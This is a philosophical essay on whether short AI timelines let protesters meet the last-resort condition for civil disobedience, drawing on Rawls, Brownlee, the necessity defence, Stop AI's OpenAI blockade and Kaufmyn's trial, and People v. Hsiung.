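# Short AI timelines and the last-resort requirement for civil disobedience

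## What the last-resort requirement asks of protesters

Civil disobedience is a deliberate, conscientious and communicative breach of law, meant to change a law or policy. Rosa Parks practised it in 1955 when she kept her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and Gandhi did in 1930 when he collected salt by the Arabian Sea in defiance of the Salt Act. Philosophers who defend the practice usually attach conditions, and one of the most widely accepted is the last-resort requirement, under which protesters may break the law only when no reasonable lawful alternative remains. Lawful alternatives include voting, lobbying, litigation and permitted marches.

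Some people who protest against the development of advanced AI think that the last-resort requirement no longer binds them, or that they have already met it. They argue that transformative AI, meaning AI able to replace humans at most important cognitive work, may on some forecasts arrive within a few years, possibly before a legislature could pass a law and bring it into force. Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on timeline forecasts. These give a probability distribution, or just a median date, for when a defined level of AI will arrive, and most forecasters pick a narrower milestone than "transformative". The argument also depends on the purpose of the last-resort requirement, which philosophers have settled less firmly than the phrase suggests.

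### Breaking the law one opposes, or a different one

Most of the modern debate starts from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from that book, defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing law or policy. Later writers have trimmed the definition. Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for a Canadian court trying two climate activists, keeps the conscientious and communicative parts but treats non-violence and fidelity to the legal system as factors that help justify an act rather than define it. A definition that required fidelity would exclude Gandhi, whose aims were revolutionary.

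Parks broke the rule she objected to, which makes her disobedience direct. Indirect disobedience means breaking a law one does not object to, typically a trespass law or traffic ordinance, to protest something else. Rawls allows both, and reasonably argues that nobody should have to commit treason to object to a vague and harsh treason statute. Sometimes direct disobedience is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of a same-sex couple who cannot marry in violation of a ban on same-sex marriage, because no official will marry them.

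Most opponents of AI development have no obvious law to disobey directly, because no statute orders anyone to train a large model. They block doors or trespass instead. The distinction between direct and indirect disobedience is not always clear. *United States v. Schoon* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, gives the civil rights lunch-counter sit-ins as its example of direct disobedience. A later text of the opinion adds people who block the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city has ordered into its drinking water, since they stop a law from taking effect in a specific instance. Chaining the doors of an AI company would not seem to fit even this wider category, because the company is doing lawful business, not carrying out a statute.

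According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, people who disobey indirectly have, other things equal, no objection to the law they break, so they can justify breaking it only by the act's value as communication. They do not have to show that they tried a direct breach first. On Brownlee's reading, "last resort" applies to the decision to break any law at all, while a separate condition of restraint covers the choice of which law to break.

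### Rawls's conditions

Rawls wrote for the special case of a nearly just society with a democratic constitution whose legitimacy the protesters accept. Protesters in such a society have conflicting duties to comply with what a majority has enacted and to oppose injustice. Rawls offers three conditions for deciding when the duty to oppose injustice may take precedence. He treats all three as presumptions and says there will no doubt be situations where they do not hold.

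One of Rawls's conditions is that civil disobedience should respond to a substantial and clear injustice, by which he mainly means a violation of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. He would exclude most economic policy because judging it takes speculative beliefs, a lot of statistics and "plain hunch". This is a problem for anyone protesting against a technology whose worst dangers lie in the future. Critics have long found the restriction too tight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin, replying to Ronald Dworkin, called the line between justice and policy flimsy and thought that protesters should be free to target climate policy. Rawls also thought that groups with equally good grounds for protest ought to coordinate, because the disorder could damage a just constitution if many of them acted at once.

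Rawls's second condition for civil disobedience is last resort. He supposes that the protesters have already made normal appeals to the majority in good faith and that these have failed. The political parties were indifferent, attempts at repeal got nowhere, and legal demonstrations had no success. But he does not require protesters to exhaust legal means, which would be impossible because anyone can repeat an appeal and "free speech is always possible". Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, likewise replies to critics who insist on exhaustion that an activist can always write one more letter to Congress and wait for one more election. For Rawls it is enough that past attempts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", so that a protester can reasonably think further attempts would be fruitless. Brownlee argues that these attempts need not be the protester's own, since a first-time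 disobedient can point to other people's failed efforts as well as a veteran can.

Rawls then loosens the condition further, writing that some cases may be so extreme that there may be no duty to use only legal means first. His example is a legislature that forbids the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, whom nobody could expect to respond with petitions.

An AI protester who wants to rely on this exception should note that the example is extreme because the wrong is outrageous and shows that the majority has "already convicted itself" of hostile aims, not because the harm is coming fast. A danger that the majority has overlooked, or considered and discounted, would be a different kind of extreme case, which Rawls neither includes nor rules out. When he mentions time, he mostly counsels patience. He thinks basic liberties would be more secure if citizens turned to disobedience "after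 a decent period of time" for ordinary appeals, and the clear case he sums up at the end involves a violation that has gone on for an extended period. He does allow for situations that leave people no time to make their case, but he does so in discussing conscientious refusal, where someone declines to obey an order without trying to persuade the public.

Rawls's text gives weak support to an exemption based on urgency. Rawls treats last resort as a presumption with open-ended exceptions, which leaves room for new ones, but anyone who proposes this exemption still has to argue for it.

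### Tried first, or shown to be useless

Suppose someone near you is badly hurt. You have called an ambulance, but it has not come. You have a car, but your licence has expired. Uniacke, a philosopher who writes on self-defence and just war, uses this case to ask how long you ought to wait before you drive.

On a sequential reading of last resort, lawful steps must be tried first. You call an ambulance, wait a reasonable time, and drive the patient yourself only if it doesn't come. On a comparative reading, the requirement is met if no lawful step would work, even if none has been tried. If you know that the nearest ambulance is ninety minutes away and the patient has only thirty, you can drive without calling anybody. You still cannot drive if a competent, licensed driver is available, because that driver could lawfully take the patient.

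Philosophers of war have examined last resort more thoroughly than philosophers of protest, because just war theory has its own last-resort condition. Aloyo's *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* distinguishes a strict version, which requires a state to try every peaceful option before it fights, from versions that require it to try only options with a reasonable chance of success, and only for a reasonable time. The strict version fails because, as Michael Walzer objects, there is always something else to try, so a state can never know that it has reached the last option. Aloyo adds that waiting can do harm, since sanctions with little prospect of success use up time in which other means might have saved lives.

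The comparative reading is also untidy, because there is no clear point at which every alternative has been ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war points out that alternatives nearly always have some chance of working. If the peaceful option does less harm but is also less likely to succeed, one has to ask whether the harm it avoids is worth the lower odds, and people will judge that trade-off differently.

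Rawls combines the sequential and comparative readings. He requires that appeals have already failed, which is sequential, but these failures matter because they are evidence that further appeals would be fruitless, which is comparative. Brownlee's version is entirely comparative. A lawful alternative counts only if it is reasonable, and a route that could work in principle does not count if the crisis will keep outpacing it. Brownlee calls such a route "relatively futile."

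On the sequential reading, a short deadline reduces how long protesters must try lawful means before turning to civil disobedience. If the harm is three years away, a fair trial of those means cannot require ten years of lobbying. Protesters must still try them for some time, and one who has not needs Rawls's exception or something like it. On the comparative reading, that protester needs no exception. A law that would take effect in year six cannot prevent a harm that arrives in year three, so lobbying for it is not an alternative to civil disobedience, even if no one has tried it.

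The AI protesters' argument therefore fits the comparative reading best, but that reading rests on predictions. The sequential reading rests on a record that a sceptic can inspect, such as letters, meetings and bills that died in committee. Uniacke describes comparative judgements as mainly about "what will or is likely to happen if". With an ambulance, the predictions are short-range and familiar, but the protester has to predict when AI of a certain kind will arrive, how fast a legislature could move if pressed, and what an illegal protest would add to a legal one. People who are keen to act tend to make errors in these predictions that favour acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a state can in principle meet the last-resort condition long before an enemy attacks, but warns that in practice people nearly always overrate what force will achieve. A mistaken sit-in does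 far less harm than a mistaken invasion, so the warning applies to protesters too, though less strongly.

### Why go through lawful routes at all

The usual argument for the last-resort requirement begins with a duty to obey the law in a reasonably just democracy. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reasons that if people have a pro tanto obligation to follow the law (one that holds unless something weightier defeats it), they also have a pro tanto obligation to use legal channels before illegal ones. The underlying reason is that citizens disagree about AI and use elections and legislation to decide what to do despite their disagreement. Someone who breaks the law to get her way, after losing that contest or before entering it, seems to claim a larger say than other citizens have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records harsher forms of this complaint,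 including charges of political "blackmail" and arrogance.

Rawls holds that if one minority may disobey, so may any other minority in relevantly similar circumstances. A group convinced that faster AI would cure diseases and that every month of regulatory delay kills people could also say that it has no time for ordinary politics. A protester who claims that urgency exempts them from the last-resort requirement must therefore either accept the same exemption for that group or explain how the cases differ.

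Many philosophers now reject the argument's starting point, a general duty to obey the law. The current encyclopedia entry describes an "anarchist turn" in which most theorists of civil disobedience begin by doubting that such a duty exists. Brownlee objects instead that the procedures are less fair than the argument assumes, since the loudest voices in democratic politics tend to belong to rich people who gain from keeping things as they are. Martin Luther King Jr. went further. As Suber reports, he argued that disobedience can still be necessary when channels are open in theory but obstructed in practice, and that past a certain point, patience with an injustice helps to keep it going.

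Despite these objections, a more modest reason for the requirement remains. Uniacke traces necessity conditions in general to a directive to avoid needless harm in pursuit of a legitimate cause. Blocking a road does some harm to strangers, and that harm is needless if a permitted march would have worked as well.

The two reasons support different readings. If the point is to avoid needless harm, the comparative reading is sufficient, and urgency is one more fact to weigh. If the point is respect for people who disagree, then predicting that they would refuse is a poor substitute for asking them. Fellow citizens may well feel slighted when a protester decides, on their behalf, that nobody could have persuaded them in time, whereas an ambulance service is not slighted when a driver decides not to wait for it. This suggests that a protester who accepts the democratic rationale owes the public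 at least an early and serious attempt at persuasion, even when time is short. It does not make the sequential reading right in every emergency, because a hearing that ends after the harm has happened is worth little to anyone.

### The necessity defence

Criminal law has its own relative of the moral test. The necessity defence lets a defendant escape conviction by showing that the offence averted a greater harm. The model jury instruction on the subject, the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which the court's circuit last revised in June 2025, has four elements for ordinary cases:

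1. The defendant faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. The defendant reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. The defendant reasonably anticipated that the conduct would prevent that harm.
4. There were no other reasonable legal alternatives to breaking the law.

Imminent here means about to happen, not merely likely at some later time. The defendant has to prove that every element is more likely than not, by an objective standard, so sincere belief is not enough. Schwartz calls the Ninth Circuit's version typical of federal law but notes that no single definition holds across the United States. *The Climate Necessity Defense* (Vachon and Hamilton, 2024) lists much the same elements for the District of Columbia. The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, is looser and does not list imminence as a separate element.

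The causal link is especially hard to establish for indirect protest. In *Schoon*, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson in December 1989, splashed simulated blood on the counters and walls, and obstructed its work to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit observed that a prisoner who flees a burning cell averts his own death by fleeing, whereas obstructing a tax office could stop killings only if Congress then changed its mind. The moral argument about AI has the same gap, because a protester who blocks a doorway to win a law is relying on the legislature whose slowness was the reason for the protest. The argument from time therefore needs a further premise, either that disobedience makes legislators move faster or that it gets companies to stop without legislation.

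The judges openly applied two standards to legal alternatives. They would not expect the prisoner to wait in his cell because someone might conceivably rescue him, which is comparative reasoning. For protesters, however, they treated petitioning Congress as an adequate alternative no matter how unlikely it was to succeed. That rule fits neither reading of last resort, since someone who had petitioned for thirty years and failed would still, in law, have an alternative left. The court held that the defence was unavailable for indirect protest against congressional policy. It deliberately did not base this on imminence, because it thought some indirect protests do concern imminent harm. Under such a rule, proving that dangerous AI was months away would not be enough to make the defence available.

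None of this settles whether the protester acted wrongly. Much of the reasoning in *Schoon* concerns the role of courts. The judges did not want to choose among political causes or take over decisions that the Constitution gives to Congress and the president. That division of labour does not bind a citizen deciding what to do. Rawls says that no official reading of a society's political principles binds us morally, "not even when it is given by a supreme court or legislature". He also expects justified protesters to accept the legal consequences of what they do, and he asks courts to reduce or suspend the penalty when the protest was justifiable. That request would make little sense if a conviction showed that the protest was unjustified. An acquittal does not show that a protest was justified, either. Vachon and Hamilton, writing for lawyers who advise climate activists, count a jury's sympathies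 among the reasons to hope for an acquittal.

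## The argument as Stop AI made it, in public and in court

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently. It defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains, which is a stricter standard than transformative AI. Since 2024 its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI. One of them, retired computer science teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial for doing so in 2026 and went to jail. Her case brought the argument from short timelines into a criminal court, though it is unclear how much of it the jury could consider.

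### The argument in five steps

Stop AI makes its case in an undated public proposal, in which the latest dated quotation comes from November 2024. One passage deals with the time remaining until AGI arrives. The group never mentions last resort there, and it leaves one premise (the third below) mostly unstated. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction, and nobody could undo the damage.
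2. AGI may arrive within a few years, perhaps within one or two.
3. A law that would stop AGI will take longer than that to pass and bring into force.
4. So waiting for such a law is not a real alternative to acting now.
5. So breaking the law now, without violence, meets the last-resort requirement.

Stop AI supports the first premise by arguing that no experiment could prove that AGI would stay safe forever, and that "there is no turning off a superintelligence". It defines superintelligence as AI that vastly outperforms all human intelligence. The group places the point of no return before the catastrophe, when AI becomes better than the best human researcher at inventing new AI and so starts to improve its own design. The deadline for protesters is therefore a research advance that could come well before anyone is hurt.

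Stop AI supports its claim about when AGI will arrive by quoting people who have held senior posts at AI companies. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "next year". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that AGI was less than a decade away, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave even odds in 2011 that it would come by 2028. Some of this could be salesmanship, and "less than a decade" could mean much longer than a few years. Stop AI concedes that they and the group itself may be wrong. It relies more on the argument that wrongly dismissing short timelines would be worse than wrongly believing in them. It says that if five years pass without AGI, "then that is fine", but that "we can not be wrong on short timelines".

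The asymmetry makes the second premise much easier to defend, because it now requires only a real chance that AGI will arrive early. But it also depends on a false alarm doing little harm. That is roughly true of chaining an office door, but not of meeting the group's demands, which include destroying every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Stop AI would also cap the computing power used to train any neural network, and it says that even "infrastructure collapse" would be better than extinction. A society that had accepted that trade would not think the mistake was fine if AGI turned out to be forty years away.

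Stop AI leaves the premise about legislation unstated. Its closest statement is a complaint that companies release AI developments faster than people in government, "who are often AI novices", can understand them. Elsewhere it calls the US government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI. A slow legislature might act in time if someone hurried it. But if the legislature refuses to act, it would not do so even with decades to spare, so short timelines would not be the reason lawful means fail.

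Stop AI also cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. This is awkward for anyone relying on Rawls, who had in mind a majority that past appeals had shown to be immovable or apathetic. If most people already agree, the obstacle is officials who ignore them, and elections exist partly to replace such officials. The group can answer that the next election may come too late. It can also reply that a protester who acts for a majority is not claiming a larger say than other citizens have. This second reply is limited, because many people who want regulators to prevent superintelligence may not want existing models destroyed. The group's demand also accounts for some of the futility of legal appeals, since a permanent ban would presumably take longer to enact than a licensing rule or a temporary pause.

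Even if all three premises are granted, legislation is only one lawful route, so the argument also has to rule out litigation and permitted protest. Stop AI gives two accounts of why disobedience would work faster. In one, civil disobedience and ordinary protest draw in 3.5% of the population, or about twelve million people in the United States. The group takes this threshold from Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns against tyrannical governments. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that about 20 members turned out on the morning the trial opened. A group that thinks Congress cannot act within two years needs a reason to think it can recruit twelve million people in that time.

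Stop AI's other, more direct account is that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. If that were true, the speed of legislation would hardly matter. The group offers little evidence for it beyond Just Stop Oil, a British campaign that it credits with ending new oil and gas licences. That example involves pressure on a government, so it fits the first account better. The proposal admits that peaceful disobedience "may not work either" but calls it worth trying anyway. The argument needs a stronger claim than this, because a lawful campaign with poor odds would be worth trying on the same grounds.

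### What the conclusion would allow

"Meets the last-resort requirement" is vague. It could mean that protesters may skip lawful steps altogether, start them without finishing them, or pursue them while breaking the law.

The argument for skipping lawful steps depends on the comparative reading of last resort and requires the most evidence. Given a deadline of one to three years and a demand for a permanent ban, it is not absurd to be confident that Congress would act too late. It is harder to justify the same confidence about all lawful routes together.

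A short deadline best supports the conclusion that protesters may leave lawful steps unfinished. Justifying this takes less prediction than justifying skipping those steps entirely, but more evidence of having tried. Suppose a bill has sat in committee for a year, its sponsors see no prospect of a vote before the next session, and the protesters expect AGI before then. The protesters have tried a lawful route, and what they learned supports their prediction that the remaining steps would take too long.

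A protester who combines lobbying with civil disobedience need not think legislation hopeless, and may even have it as the goal. But lobbying for a bill seems to concede that a reasonable lawful alternative remains. The best reply is that lobbying works only in combination with civil disobedience. If a bill would take six years unaided but two with a series of arrests keeping it in the news, lobbying alone was never a real alternative. This reply holds only if arrests do speed up bills, which is an empirical question.

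Stop AI's conduct mostly fits this last version. Its plan pairs civil disobedience with "traditional protests", and it addresses its demands to governments. The lawful efforts that reporters have described came mainly after the blockade for which Kaufmyn stood trial. In the autumn of 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the group's best-known member, went on hunger strike for 30 days outside the offices of Anthropic, another AI company. After her conviction in 2026, Kaufmyn talked about winning over San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies" (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). This sequence nearly reverses the order Rawls had in mind, but it is not inconsistent, since people who think they may die soon have reason to try everything. However, the group invoked necessity on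 the day of the blockade, and that plea requires the boldest version of the argument, in which no reasonable legal alternative remains.

### The chained door

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in San Francisco, which was closed for the weekend. Brian Krans, who photographed the protest, describes it in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors and invited onlookers to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter said they had a "right of necessity" to take non-violent action against "an imminent threat to our lives". He then chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it with others.

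OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and the others refused. The police cited them and cut the chain.

The offer makes it unusually easy to judge what the illegal part of a protest adds, because the protesters could have kept the same place, audience, banners and speeches, and given up only the chain and a few feet of ground. If they wanted to tell passers-by about extinction, they could have done so nearly as well from the pavement, and Uniacke's directive to avoid needless harm would seem to favour moving. The chain mattered in principle if the aim was to stop work at OpenAI, but less work was being done there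 on a Saturday.

Reichstadter's defence is that blocking the doors brought worldwide attention and eventually led to a subpoena for Altman, which a protest on the pavement would not have produced. He has a point, since arrest and prosecution can reach people whom a lawful demonstration would not, and the group said it was going to trial to publicise its cause. This makes the chain a means of communication, as one would expect of indirect disobedience. But it doesn't make the chain a means of averting an imminent threat, which is how Reichstadter described it while he was locking the door.

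### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner over the group's protests at OpenAI, and none of the three denied blocking the doors. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge and issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had separated from the group and did not appear. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* reports that the case moved to 5 December, and KQED reported that it then moved to 29 January.

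Outside the November hearing, Kaufmyn put the argument about time more bluntly than the proposal does. She said the defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and asked what anyone else would do if they believed it. The question is morally fair and shows she was sincere, but California law requires a defendant's belief in the necessity to be objectively reasonable as well as honest.

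The court quashed the subpoena in December. In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to subpoena Altman again for that defence. On the first day of the trial, the judge had not yet decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably last ten days if he did and fewer if he did not.

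The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference charge because of First Amendment issues. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and fines and fees that she could settle with 128 hours of community service. Good-time credit halves such a term, so she expected to serve seven days. She began on 14 August and was apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest* (2026).

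The public record does not show whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions a ruling on the defence or an instruction to the jury. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The jury may have weighed the defence and rejected it, but the statement could equally be the journalist's interpretation of a guilty verdict.

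Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her because of his testimony. The jury presumably heard something about the dangers of AI, but a judge can admit evidence for one purpose and bar it for another, so Russell's testimony does not prove that the jury was allowed to consider the necessity defence. The verdict doesn't settle this either, because jurors would have convicted on these facts if they had never heard of the defence, or if they accepted that AI might kill everyone but thought a chained door would not prevent it. The case is therefore not a finding that short timelines fail to justify lawbreaking.

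### *People v. Hsiung*

On 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before prosecutors announced the Kaufmyn verdict, the First District of the California Court of Appeal, which covers San Francisco, ruled on the necessity defense in a case about a different kind of protest. *The PEOPLE, Plaintiff and Respondent, v. Wayne Hansen HSIUNG, Defendant and Appellant* (2026), published in full by animallaw.info, concerns "open rescues", in which animal rights activists enter farms without permission, film the conditions and take away animals they think need a vet.

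Wayne Hsiung, who co-founded the group Direct Action Everywhere, began investigating an egg farm in Sonoma County in July 2016. He showed his footage to a vet, who saw sick and injured birds and severe overcrowding. Hsiung said he had contacted the authorities dozens of times, and they took no action. A law professor gave him a written opinion that intervening would be lawful. On 29 May 2018 he led several hundred activists onto the farm. A year later, activists he had advised entered a duck farm nearby. In 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass, after the judge refused to let it consider a necessity defense.

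The appeal court agreed with that refusal. It found no emergency, so it did not decide whether necessity can ever cover harm to animals. Hsiung and his colleagues had taken legal advice, hired a vet and trained volunteers well before the event. Both incidents coincided with an animal rights conference, and Hsiung had said that "these were not hasty decisions". The judges used Merriam-Webster's definition of an emergency, "an unforeseen combination of circumstances" that calls for immediate action, and concluded that the preparations undermined any claim that Hsiung had no choice. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (2026), a law firm's note, describes this as a rejection as a matter of law, meaning that a judge can keep the defence from the jury.

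The court also relied on the lack of evidence that Hsiung had sought a search warrant. Under California law, anyone who swears before a magistrate to a belief that animal cruelty is happening at a particular place can obtain a warrant to search it, and the magistrate must issue it immediately. Hsiung's dozens of complaints therefore did not help him much. Under an older California case on prison escapes, which the court discussed at length, "a history of futile complaints" is an acceptable substitute for complaining again, but a protester who complained to the wrong office has not shown that going to the right one would have been futile.

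The court did reverse two of Hsiung's three convictions, because the trial judge had excluded evidence that he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful. Such a belief, even if mistaken, can negate the specific intent that some offences require. One of the reversed counts was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, under the same subsection of the Penal Code that prosecutors used against Kaufmyn. A jury might therefore hear evidence about the danger of AI on the question of intent even where the necessity defence is unavailable, which is another reason not to read too much into Russell's testimony.

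Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, reported that both sides had petitioned the California Supreme Court for review. The state's Attorney General objected to the reversals, complaining that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". Christopher Berry, a lawyer for an animal rights organisation that supported Hsiung, criticised the court's idea of an emergency. He argued that cruelty does not stop being an emergency because it is ongoing, and that an emergency exists when the cruelty persists, every lawful avenue has failed and law enforcement will not act.

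### Planning for a danger that is years away

In the egg farm case, it is reasonable to infer from the long planning that there was no emergency. Hsiung had nearly two years between his first investigation and the mass entry, and in that time he organised several hundred people. He could have used a small part of it to swear a complaint before a magistrate, a remedy that works in days.

But the inference depends on how long the remedy takes. Suppose a ship's doctor discovers that a diabetic passenger's insulin will run out in ten days, and the ship is twenty days from port. Somebody else's locked container holds more insulin, and she spends three days working out how to open it without spoiling the rest of the cargo. Her careful planning does not show that she had a lawful alternative, because she never had one. The situation already counts as an emergency, even though the harm is still a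 week away, because help would arrive too late.

If Stop AI's premises are true, its position resembles the doctor's. The protesters spent three months preparing a blockade, but that doesn't show that three months was enough time to pass a law. The dictionary definition is even less suitable here, because a court that took "unforeseen" literally would find no emergency whenever someone had forecast the danger. It would also treat careful protesters worse than reckless ones. Hsiung's activists trained in non-violence and wore protective suits to avoid infecting the birds, and the court counted both as evidence of planning. Civil disobedience is deliberate by definition, so a court that holds deliberation against the defendant will rarely find civil disobedience necessary.

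The judges could easily accept that last point. They quoted an earlier opinion, in a missile-plant trespass case, which granted that later generations may see some unlawful protests as necessary. It held that this can be judged only "from a distance, and then not with legal precision", and that protesters must bear the consequences until then. California treats the necessity defence as a policy decision not to punish someone who has committed a crime, so it keeps the defence very limited.

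The court also has a better argument than the dictionary definition. One thing that counted against Hsiung was that the date of his action depended on the activists' calendar instead of the animals' condition. In the doctor's case, the need for insulin determines when to act. Reports of the OpenAI protest on 22 February 2025 give no sign that anything due to happen there that day would have made the following week too late. When a harm is expected some time in the next few years, protesters can almost always act on another day, and forecasts may change in the meantime. An imminence requirement gives judges something they can check. Without it, they would have to decide whether a defendant's forecast was good enough.

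Reichstadter answers that "no one knows how close that edge is", so any day might be the last safe one. This has some force, because if one more day of waiting is always acceptable, a protester can keep waiting until the danger has arrived. But the same reasoning would make every day an emergency for as long as the uncertainty lasted, which could be decades. It is also hard to see how a court could confine the argument to AI.

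A protester might avoid forecasts by pointing to harm that is already happening. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! from jail that AI was fuelling surveillance, had already taken many jobs, and was causing suicides and killings. That argument would be closer to Berry's account of an ongoing emergency, but it differs from the animal case in another way. Cruelty to animals is already a crime in California, so Hsiung could say that he was doing what the police should have done, whereas no law forbids building AGI. The court's second reason doesn't apply to the AI protester, because there is no warrant procedure that she failed to use, but she also has no public policy to enforce. The federal judges in *Schoon* also treated petitioning the legislature as an adequate alternative, however poor its prospects.

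Congress might well not act within Kaufmyn's timeline of one to three years, but that is still too long for a court that requires the harm to be in the immediate future. A different timeline would not obviously have served her better. If AGI were ten years away, there would be time to try the legislature. If it were a week away, the imminence requirement would be much easier to meet, but a sit-in would have almost no time to change minds, and she would have had to show that chaining the front door could stop the work itself.

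## When a lawful route is too slow to count as an alternative

Courts that require imminent harm will reject most AI protesters' claims, however good the protesters' forecasts are. Moral philosophers need not require imminence, and Brownlee explains in some detail how a lack of time could satisfy the last-resort requirement. The Canadian court for which she wrote her expert report admitted only parts of its pages on the history, definition and democratic role of civil disobedience. It did not admit her analysis of last resort, so the case for that analysis rests on philosophical argument.

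### A bucket of water and a burning house

Brownlee holds that a lawful alternative is reasonable only if it might work. She applies this only to situations that are already morally urgent, roughly those where people's survival or fundamental freedoms are at stake. She thinks it would be unconscionable in such a situation to do something one knows is wholly futile.

An action is absolutely futile if it could never achieve its goal, such as standing on one's head to cure cancer. It is relatively futile if it could work but too slowly, such as fighting a house fire one bucket of water at a time. The fire may eventually go out, but by then the house will be gone. On Brownlee's account, voting and lobbying are relatively futile if the crisis grows faster than they can change policy, or if it may become impossible to remedy before they do.

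Either condition is enough, but they require different evidence. A house fire visibly grows, so a bystander can see that buckets of water aren't putting it out. The argument about AGI relies mostly on irremediability. There may be no visible damage before the point of no return, and a law that could be fully effective if it took effect a month before that point would be useless if it took effect a month after. The protester therefore can't cite mounting damage as proof that lawful politics is too slow, so she needs an estimate of when the point of no return will come.

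Brownlee argues that a standard of absolute futility, which allows lawbreaking only when lawful means could never work, would rule out all civil disobedience in a democracy, because "you can always vote". She thinks the United States Supreme Court in effect told women this in 2022, when it ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Between elections, thousands of women and girls would have to carry unwanted pregnancies, and a vote cast after the birth would come too late to help them.

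This argument should persuade anyone who thinks some civil disobedience in a democracy has been justified, but not someone who thinks none has, since that person will accept the conclusion. It shows only that a lawful route needs more than a bare possibility of success to count as an alternative. One could agree and still hold that a route counts if it has, say, a one-in-five chance of working in time. Brownlee doesn't give a number, but she requires that the lawful means be likely to remain futile, so one unsuccessful session in Congress would not be enough.

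The fire example also shows why Brownlee lets a first-time protester rely on other people's failures. If many people's buckets have not put out the fire, she argues, it would be "quixotic" to expect one more to make the difference. Whether disobedience is a last resort then depends on the situation rather than the protester's own record. Her favourite example, Rosa Parks, would meet even a stricter test that required a personal record of lawful effort. Parks joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1943 and became secretary of its Montgomery chapter. She spent the next decade pushing for voter registration, desegregated schools and justice for black victims of white violence.

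The bucket argument needs some care, though, because one more bucket rarely makes the difference in any campaign, including the ones that win. If that were a sufficient reason to stop, everyone could stop for the same reason, and a fire that fifty people could have put out would burn the house down. The test is whether all the lawful effort that people could reasonably muster would still be too slow. A young movement has fewer past failures to cite as evidence of this. Climate activists have decades of them, while opponents of AGI have a much shorter record and must rely more heavily on prediction to argue that lawful efforts are futile.

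If lawful means can be relatively futile, urgency changes which of them count as reasonable alternatives, but the last-resort requirement still applies. Any lawful means that is quick enough still counts, so if a protester had grounds to ask a court for an order that could halt the work within weeks, a three-year deadline would not excuse her from asking. A route she has ruled out can also become a reasonable alternative again, for example if forecast timelines lengthen or a legislature starts using emergency procedures. Brownlee leaves it to activists, scientists and civil servants to judge whether Canada's governments had begun to show political will, adding only that a little political will would not defeat the protesters' claim if the crisis was still outpacing it.

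She is less careful when she says that denying the need for lawbreaking in a crisis amounts to saying that a person of conscience "might reasonably do nothing". Someone who denies that need may still recommend lobbying. She gives the example of a child drowning in a pond, where we should at least shout for help. I agree, but shouting for help is legal, so the example shows only that we have to act, not that we have to break the law.

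### King on being told to wait

Brownlee draws support from Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 letter from the city jail in Birmingham, Alabama. King said he had almost concluded that the white moderate was a greater obstacle to black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan. The moderate, he wrote, agrees with the goal but "paternalistically believes he can set the timetable for another man's freedom" and constantly advises black Americans to wait for a "more convenient season".

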